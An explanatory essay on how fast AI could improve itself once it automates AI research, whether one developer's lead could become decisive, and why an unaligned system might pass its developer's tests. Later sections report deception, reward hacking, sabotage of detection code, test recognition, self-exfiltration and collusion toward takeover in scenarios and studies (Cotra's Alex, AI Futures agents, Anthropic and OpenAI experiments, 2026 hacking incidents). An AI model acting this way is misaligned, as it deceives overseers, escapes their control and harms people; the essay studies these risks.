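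But frontier models also grew enormously. If researchers can learn only from experiments close to the size of the best current model, each useful experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and companies did not respond by replacing experiments with more researchers. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

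Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for the computing power that companies use for research, so they assumed it was always one third of what the companies used for training. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing power that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which would make the ratio nine rather than one third. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data can show very little about what companies do when it changes. Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate could be "badly wrong". The first falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold,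 when they price computing power differently, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

When software improves on a fixed stock of chips, the size of useful experiments strongly affects how much the chips limit research. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of today's size. As long as experiments of that size remain informative, the fixed supply of chips hardly slows its research. But the same training run also achieves twice as much, so the company's best model becomes larger in effect. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in very large models, yet researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones.

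A σ below 1 still leaves room for a large speed-up. Suppose that chips and labour start out equally important. Unlimited labour can then multiply the pace of research by at most

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The maximum speed-up is twofold if σ is 0.5, eightfold at 0.75 and 32-fold at 0.83. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the last case, in which even an endless supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The scenario needs much less than that. In this formula, a shortage of chips rules out a tenfold speed-up if σ is below about 0.77.

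Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which σ is 1. Extra labour always helps, but with the chips fixed it counts only in proportion to labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. That cuts every estimate of *r* by two thirds, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades instead of accelerating. The calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, leaves out any limit from chips, and this omission matters more than any dispute about the exact value of *r*.

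AI companies could narrow the uncertainty cheaply. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each discovers. Cunningham and colleagues propose the even cheaper step of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves.

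In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved this problem by having models attempt a task, checking the answer automatically, and training on the attempts that succeed. This method is also well suited to AI research, where an agent can change training code and measure whether the resulting model improves. It is poorly suited to biology, because checking an answer may require a slow and noisy laboratory experiment.

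A shortage of data might therefore limit what an explosion affects without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones improved at the old pace. That would give most of society more time to adapt, but it would be less comforting to a company's safety team, because the accelerating system would be working on its own successor.

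Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. For example, code that runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

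Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek in which automation advances fast enough to overcome such obstacles. In the model, an explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. But the result concerns when growth becomes infinite, and it includes hardware improvements, so it doesn't show that one company could achieve an explosion with the chips it already owns. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they matter.

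Deciding what to work on is probably the hardest part of AI research to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

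There is even less evidence on long training runs, and Chan and colleagues found none that directly shows how much these runs would slow an explosion. Better methods can shorten the runs. Whitfill and Wu mention one measured example, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. It would take about 110 successive improvements of that size to shorten a three-month run to one month.

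### What AI companies have measured

AI companies can also look for the combined effect of these obstacles by measuring how much of their research AI does and how much AI has sped up their work.

In March 2026, AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, with only broad human oversight. By August, according to Chan and colleagues, it was doing 26%. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody independent has confirmed them.

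Even if the figure is right, 26% is far short of an explosion. If the remaining 74% of the work took people as long as before and no task could stand in for another, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which lets tasks replace one another to some extent, gives a ceiling of about 2.2 times, however much AI labour the company has. Both calculations leave out Claude's help with much of the other 74%. How fast the share rose therefore matters more than its level. At 90%, even the lower ceiling would be tenfold.

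Staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures of between 1.4 and 2 times from a METR survey of technical workers, and roughly 4 times from the report Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them, but the upward trend is hard to dismiss.

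OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

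Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Raising the score by one point takes roughly 15% more training efficiency. They assume an *r* of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to gain the next point. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

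On these figures, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the feedback loop still adds a good deal. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, the total eventually comes to two and a half times the original improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising.

The comparison between 9% and 15% is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that training efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs are still tripling, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI companies are already above it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

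The 9% may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues describe another estimate, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by 0.15 to 0.3. Companies don't publish that share. If it were a fifth, each point would add only 3 to 6%, and to reach 15% a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. The multiplier comes from 2023 estimates, before coding agents existed, so this estimate isn't conclusive either.

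A strong feedback loop should make the index rise faster. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had been growing by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. But Epoch's more recent figures, which run to September 2026, show growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* why the promised acceleration was missing. He interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

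Naam's argument is the stronger one for the past two years. AI now does most of the coding at companies like Anthropic, and the index has kept rising at about the same rate. But Anthropic's 26% is much more recent, and a new way of doing research takes time to produce a better model. If AI is leading most of the research in late 2027 and the index is still rising by about 15 points a year, that would be strong evidence that some other obstacle has become the limit on progress.

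### How far METR's time horizons can be trusted

The trend forecasters cite most often is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

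METR calculated in January that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates are slower than the 89-day figure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimates roughly four months.

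Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend and find that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The result depends a great deal on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a 40-hour working week gives:

| Doubling time | Length of task by mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6 weeks |
| 4 months | About 10 months |
| 89 days | About 4.5 years |

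The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it can no longer measure the best systems reliably. Without longer tasks, its tests can't show whether the trend has continued since spring 2026. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. This matters less, since a 20% cut equals only about five weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

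A horizon is also based on a 50% success rate at computer tasks with a clear result. Research projects often have no clear result, and a company that relied on AI to run one for months would want a much higher success rate. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that succeed on tests don't always make people more productive in practice.

The trend is much more useful for estimating when AI could take over research than for estimating how fast progress would go afterwards. Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more researchers throughout the period, which could explain the steady doubling without any contribution from AI.

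### What forecasters expect

The date when powerful AI arrives does not determine how fast it will then improve, though forecasts of the first are often used as forecasts of the second. AI might match human researchers in 2028 but take 20 years to far surpass them, or match them in 2050 and far surpass them within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks only whether and when AGI will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest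 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed gave no common estimate of how fast AI would advance once AI research was automated. Twenty called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One researcher at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, because it seemed to him "much more gradual."

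Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen confident objections repeatedly turn out to be false. A professor said that academics who don't criticise come across as uninformed, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress and attract people who already hold this view. Both groups could plausibly be biased in these ways, so neither group's view is a safe guide.

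The interviews are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. They found some participants through other participants, one author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions into categories. The interviews also took place a year before Anthropic reported its 26%.

Nathan Lambert, one of the sceptics, predicts in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that within a few years AI will be about 95% reliable at many tasks it once managed only 1 to 5% of the time. He doesn't expect systems so intelligent that they transform whole fields.

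| Source | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI Futures Project | Speed: time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median 13 months, with an 80% interval from 3 months to more than 70 years |
| Chan and colleagues | Speed: time for software progress to become ten times faster after full automation | About 17 months, if *r* stays near 1.4 and nothing else slows research |
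| Forethought | Size: how much software could improve after full automation | 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent pace |
| Chan and colleagues | Arrival: AI that can complete months-long research projects | Mid-2028, if the recent trend continues |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Arrival: AGI on a demanding definition | 80% by 2100, with a median of 2050 if it arrives by then |
| Field and colleagues | Whether automated research leads to an explosion | Most accept that it could, and 16 of 25 interviews include technical doubts |
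| Interconnects | The kind of progress over the next few years | Broad, steady gains and no explosion |
| Thorstad | Whether intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind | Unlikely, with no figure given |

The first two rows give similar figures but start from different points. Kokotajlo and Lifland begin when AI has mastered coding but still lacks research judgment, and Chan and colleagues begin when it can do everything. The 17-month figure is also calculated from one set of assumptions, while the 13-month figure is the middle of an interval that spans most of a century.

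The panel's median of 2050 is indirect evidence about speed. Anyone who thought that companies would automate AI research by 2030 and then improve their systems ten times faster would expect AI to master nearly every desk job soon afterwards. An expert who answers 2050 must therefore doubt that automation will come so early, or that it will speed up progress so much. The survey doesn't show which, and the difference matters for safety because only the first doubt leaves room for a sudden take-off later.

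## Whether one developer's lead could become decisive

A sudden take-off could turn a short lead into a large advantage. In the earlier example of a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the leader automates its research three months before its rival. In those three months the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace while the rival makes three, so the gap in capability widens from three months' worth to 30. After that they move at the same speed, and the rival remains three months behind in calendar time.

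The gap narrows if progress slows down. If the leader runs out of easy improvements and falls back to the old pace, the rival continues at ten times that pace for another three months, and the gap shrinks to three months of progress at the old pace. The leader therefore has a far better system only for a limited period. Its lead is decisive if the leader or the system can do something in that period that nobody can undo later.

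The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and has equally good chips. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens | Gap in capability, as progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| The rival speeds up tenfold three months after the leader | 30 months | 3 months |
| Published research, leaks and new hires let the rival work at five times the old pace during those three months | 18 months | About 8 weeks |
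| The rival steals a month-old copy of the leader's system and can use it equally well | 10 months | 1 month |
| Both speed up on the same day, because the leader sells the rival access to its system | 3 months | 9 days |
| The rival has fewer chips and never gets beyond five times the old pace | 30 months when the rival speeds up, 90 months a year later | 6 months when the rival speeds up, 18 months a year later |

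The lead keeps growing only if the leader stays faster than its rival, which a larger stock of chips would probably help it do. A thief with few chips would also gain less from stealing the leader's system, because the system can do little research without computers to run it on. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects computing hardware to remain a key difference between developers even as AI improves.

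### What counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the world. Its holder might never use it, or might try and fail. If the holder did use it, the result could be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has ever had a decisive advantage. In the comments on Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States may have had one just after 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

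A developer's lead over its rivals differs from a system's advantage over people. A company could be two years ahead with a system that cannot act outside a secure computer, and two companies could be level while each has a system that nobody can stop. Grace also points out that AI could be far more capable than all of humanity without dominating anything, because its many copies might work for different owners with different aims.

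The scenario requires a system with an advantage over people, and a developer's lead is one way for a system to get it. Kokotajlo pictures AI systems taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than through war.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would, partly because people are averse to risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI system that cared only about how much it could gain might accept.

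### Bostrom's argument and Christiano's reply

Bostrom argued that a fast take-off favours a single project, even if a second project begins to take off before the first has finished. When progress is accelerating, a project that is only a short time behind may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. He added that the outcome depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments seize the gains, and whether being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

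In a reply to Grace's summary, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it, and so it spreads. A small group that keeps its technology to itself will normally fall behind the rest of the world, which does far more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

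AI developers have since become much larger, which weakens this argument. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same size. Christiano also described another route, in which AI research suddenly becomes the most valuable activity in the world and one company's share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this unlikely too, and expected governments to confiscate a dominant company's assets before the company could seize anyone else's.

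### A slower take-off, and a mistake

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project might win even if take-off lasted for years. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough at the faster pace. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

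Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything the world publishes as well as its own secret discoveries, while its rivals couldn't use those secrets. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Even in this slower kind of take-off, he put the chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate the world at 30% or more.

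Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens when each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars forward. The distance between them grows only a little, and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

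Suppose a project has a three-year lead over its rival and needs to be 30 years' worth of progress ahead to dominate the world. If its own discoveries make it ten times faster, and its rival speeds up by the same amount three years later, the gap reaches 30 years' worth. If public research speeds up both at the same time, the gap stays at about three years' worth, which the rival can cover in less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

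Grace argued in 2014 that until AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of a project's progress comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

The mistake weakens Kokotajlo's argument about a slow, widely shared take-off more than it weakens the scenario. When a company's own AI systems do its research, much of the acceleration is private, and the original comparison to two cars is more accurate. The important quantity is the share of the leader's progress that comes from systems only it can use. Kokotajlo's review suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

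Developers can affect that share by deciding what to sell. A company that sells its best system to every customer also speeds up the research of any rival who buys it. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves, with investors or governments funding them. He noted that DeepMind had survived for years without making a profit. Going quiet is harder for a company that needs revenue to pay for its next data centre, so the cost of chips may do more than any safety rule to keep leads short.

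### How long leads last now

No publicly released model has held a long lead since GPT-4, which topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, which Epoch AI credits to OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures are for models, so a company that replaces its own top model adds a change without losing its lead.

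Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in capability was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI puts Chinese developers an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months.

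If progress became ten times faster and the leading developer kept the acceleration to itself, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at today's pace, and a seven-month lead would equal almost six years. A leading American developer would therefore have much more to fear from another American company than from a Chinese one, unless the Chinese company stole the leader's system.

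Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The lead was still passing between developers in the first half of 2026. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the leaders would start to pull away only once AI was doing most of the research.

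Public releases can also hide a lead. Epoch relies mostly on models that outsiders can test, and it knows when a company released a model but not when the company started using it. For example, public rankings can't show how far OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is ahead of its rivals. Conversely, the index will show a lead that doesn't exist if two companies finish equally good models in the same week and one spends a month longer on testing.

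The short time each company's model stays in the lead is good evidence that companies can quickly match what their rivals release, but much weaker evidence about what they have in-house. This problem would get worse during a take-off, when a company would gain most by keeping its best system for its own research.

### Nuclear deterrence

A company could outpace all its competitors and still be unable to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

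James Fearon, a political scientist, argues against the idea that one developer's lead could become decisive in his chapter of the Perry World House volume. To make a nuclear-armed rival helpless, a state would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, there would be only a 37% chance that they all worked. The rival could make the strike harder by adding decoys.

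A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but can deter an invasion. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning about systems far more capable than we are, but Fearon has the better argument about a lead of a few months. Even if AI might design a new weapon in days, people and factories would still need much longer to build and deploy it.

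Fearon's argument is less useful against an unaligned system. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, and his one exception to his general conclusion is AI that could control the minds of the people in charge. In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins over officials without mind control, by giving them good advice, and a country can't deter a system by threatening to bomb its own capital. Nuclear weapons therefore limit a developer's or a state's power over rivals much more than a system's power over the people who trust it.

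### Sabotage by rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage any country that came close to dominating the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attack that stopped the leader's research for three months would wipe out a three-month lead, even if that lead had produced a large gap in capability.

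*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, calls the idea useful but the threat not credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that governments are unlikely to know enough about each other's progress to justify starting a war. Brundage's chapter supports the last objection. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, but they can't easily tell from outside a data centre what its computers are being used for.

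Cyberattacks would be less drastic, but Rendall and colleagues doubt they would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think a country might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

Even a weak threat of sabotage could be dangerous. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney draws on Fearon's earlier work to argue that the risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence is significant. A country that is about to become much stronger can't convincingly promise to leave its rival alone afterwards, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Sabotage could slow or prevent the scenario, but it isn't reliable. It would work best against a slow, visible take-off, in which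 a lead would also be least likely to become decisive.

### Two competitors a month behind

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing systems keeps AI 2027's fast take-off but puts two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, a month behind OpenBrain.

The competition pushes the companies to release powerful systems sooner, because they need money to build data centres. One of NeuroMorph's agents speeds up some hospital software by removing a safety check, and four patients die. The agent's records show that it knew about the risk and told nobody. After protests, Congress requires companies to submit their models for government testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris keeps its system's reasoning readable for longer because it has a reputation for reliability to protect. It eventually builds Elara-3, whose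 goals are roughly the ones Elaris intended.

OpenBrain's Agent-4 is as unaligned as before. It expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then joins forces with DeepCent's system, which is also unaligned. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The order comes too late to stop Agent-4, which copies itself to computers around the world, publishes its own weights, and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it.

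The two unaligned systems gain control of many weapons, though not of any country's nuclear command. They estimate that a world takeover attempt would have only a 10% chance of success, so they make a deal with Elara-3 instead. Under the deal, people keep the Earth, DeepCent's system gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

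Most of the original chain of events still happens: OpenBrain neglects safety, AI automates research, and people permanently lose control of two unaligned systems. But no developer's lead keeps growing. China overtakes the United States with the help of the stolen system, and then Elaris overtakes China because it has far more chips. The ending is also much less bad than the extinction in AI 2027, although humanity loses three quarters of the universe.

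The extra competitors deserve only part of the credit, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent. Its main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the course of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

The best argument offered for having several developers is that at least one of them is more likely to succeed at alignment than a single developer would be. If each of three developers had an independent 50% chance of success, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would succeed. There would also be an 87.5% chance that at least one would fail, so people would probably face an unaligned system with an aligned one on their side. The aligned system would have the truth and human support in its favour, but the unaligned one could break laws, act without permission,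 and attack wherever attack is easier than defence.

Developers' chances of building an aligned system are unlikely to be independent, because they train their systems in similar ways and hire from the same pool of researchers. If a shared method has a hidden fault, all their systems may have it, in which case there would be no trustworthy system to turn to even in a close race. Theft makes this more likely, since a rival that catches up by copying an unaligned system also has an unaligned system.

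Kokotajlo had moved away from the single-leader scenario by the time he wrote his review. The catastrophe he then found most plausible was one in which powerful AI systems in many places decide it is time to form a coalition and take power from people. None of their developers would need to be ahead of the others.

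## Why an unaligned system might be deployed

An unaligned system can do little until someone deploys it. A company might deploy a system whose goals it would reject, either because it believes the system is safe or because it has doubts but thinks waiting would be worse.

### How an unaligned system could pass every test

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* explains how a developer's own tests could mislead it. She imagines a company called Magma that uses a mix of human ratings and automatic scores to train a system called Alex to do scientific research on an ordinary computer. Magma tries hard to make Alex behave well in everyday use but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra assumes this carelessness to see what would happen without further precautions, not because she predicts it of real companies.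 She concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not.

She starts by arguing that Magma wants Alex to be honest and helpful, but its evaluators can only reward what looks honest and helpful to them. The difference matters whenever the evaluators are mistaken, biased or easy to flatter. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. Magma's evaluators presumably have blind spots too, and don't know what they are.

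Alex is also capable enough to notice this. A system that can do AI research has to understand how training works, and it will have seen a lot of evidence of how people judge things. Cotra compares it to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking. Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so it would favour a system that works out what the evaluators want to see. She calls this "playing the training game".

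Suppose the evaluators judge 98 out of 100 tasks correctly and reward a pleasing falsehood on the other two. An honest system earns the reward 98 times, while a system that plays the training game earns it all 100 times. Nobody can tell the two systems apart on the 98 tasks that the evaluators judge correctly.

Magma can correct its mistakes as it finds them. It can hire more thoughtful evaluators, make Alex justify its choices, or set traps in which lying seems to be rewarded and then penalise the lie. Cotra expects these measures to remove nearly every fault that Magma can detect. But they also give Alex a reason to work out when it is in a trap. Even if Magma removed every opportunity to gain by deceit, Alex would be rewarded only as much for honesty as for playing the game.

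Alex therefore passes every safety test. An aligned system would too, but so would a system that cared only about reward, or one that had a different goal and understood that Magma would retrain it if it misbehaved. Even a system that aimed to help people would have to play the training game to get top marks, so the marks are not evidence that a system is benevolent rather than driven by one of these other motives.

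The more often an unaligned system would fail tests, the more a clean record should reassure Magma. Suppose that Magma starts out thinking Alex is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, that an aligned system would pass every test, and that Alex passes 300. If an unaligned system had a 1% chance of failing each test, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so Magma could lower its estimate that Alex is unaligned from 50% to about 5%. But if an unaligned system recognised tests so well that it failed only one in 10,000, it would pass all 300 about 97% of the time, and Magma's estimate should fall only to 49%. In that case, a few tests that Alex couldn't distinguish from real use might help much more than hundreds more like the first 300, which would hardly change the estimate.

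After deployment, huge numbers of copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and Magma's staff judge them by crude signs such as profits. Once the copies could defeat any attempt to correct them, seizing control would serve them better than continuing to please people. Cotra expects that if Magma caught and penalised an early attempt, Alex would mostly learn to be more patient.

Cotra argues more convincingly that passing tests proves little than that training would produce a system bent on taking over. In her scenario, training scores Alex on one episode at a time, so it isn't obvious why Alex would develop goals that reach beyond the episode. Training also doesn't always find the highest-scoring strategy. Honesty might be a simpler habit to learn, and Alex might acquire it before it understood enough to cheat. Cotra has heard several such arguments and finds them unconvincing.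 She thinks it rash to assume that training will be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. She is right that nobody should rely on that assumption, but this doesn't show that training would produce a system bent on takeover.

### What recent tests have shown

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this argument in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program early so the testing software records a pass. The researchers taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked.

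The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so anyone who tested it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem.

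The experiment also gives some grounds for optimism. The researchers had told the model about the tricks in advance, and when they presented cheating as acceptable during training, it largely stopped spreading to other kinds of behaviour. However, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute reported some of this spread outside Anthropic's own training tasks, and they have published their models so that others can study them.

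Cotra's argument also requires that a system can recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert action, such as hiding what it had done. The rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and training made this more common. The model misbehaved less when the researchers made it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and such recognition would push Magma's estimate from 5% towards 49%.

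Evidence also came from real failures in 2026. Several Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations but had a working internet connection. In its alignment assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

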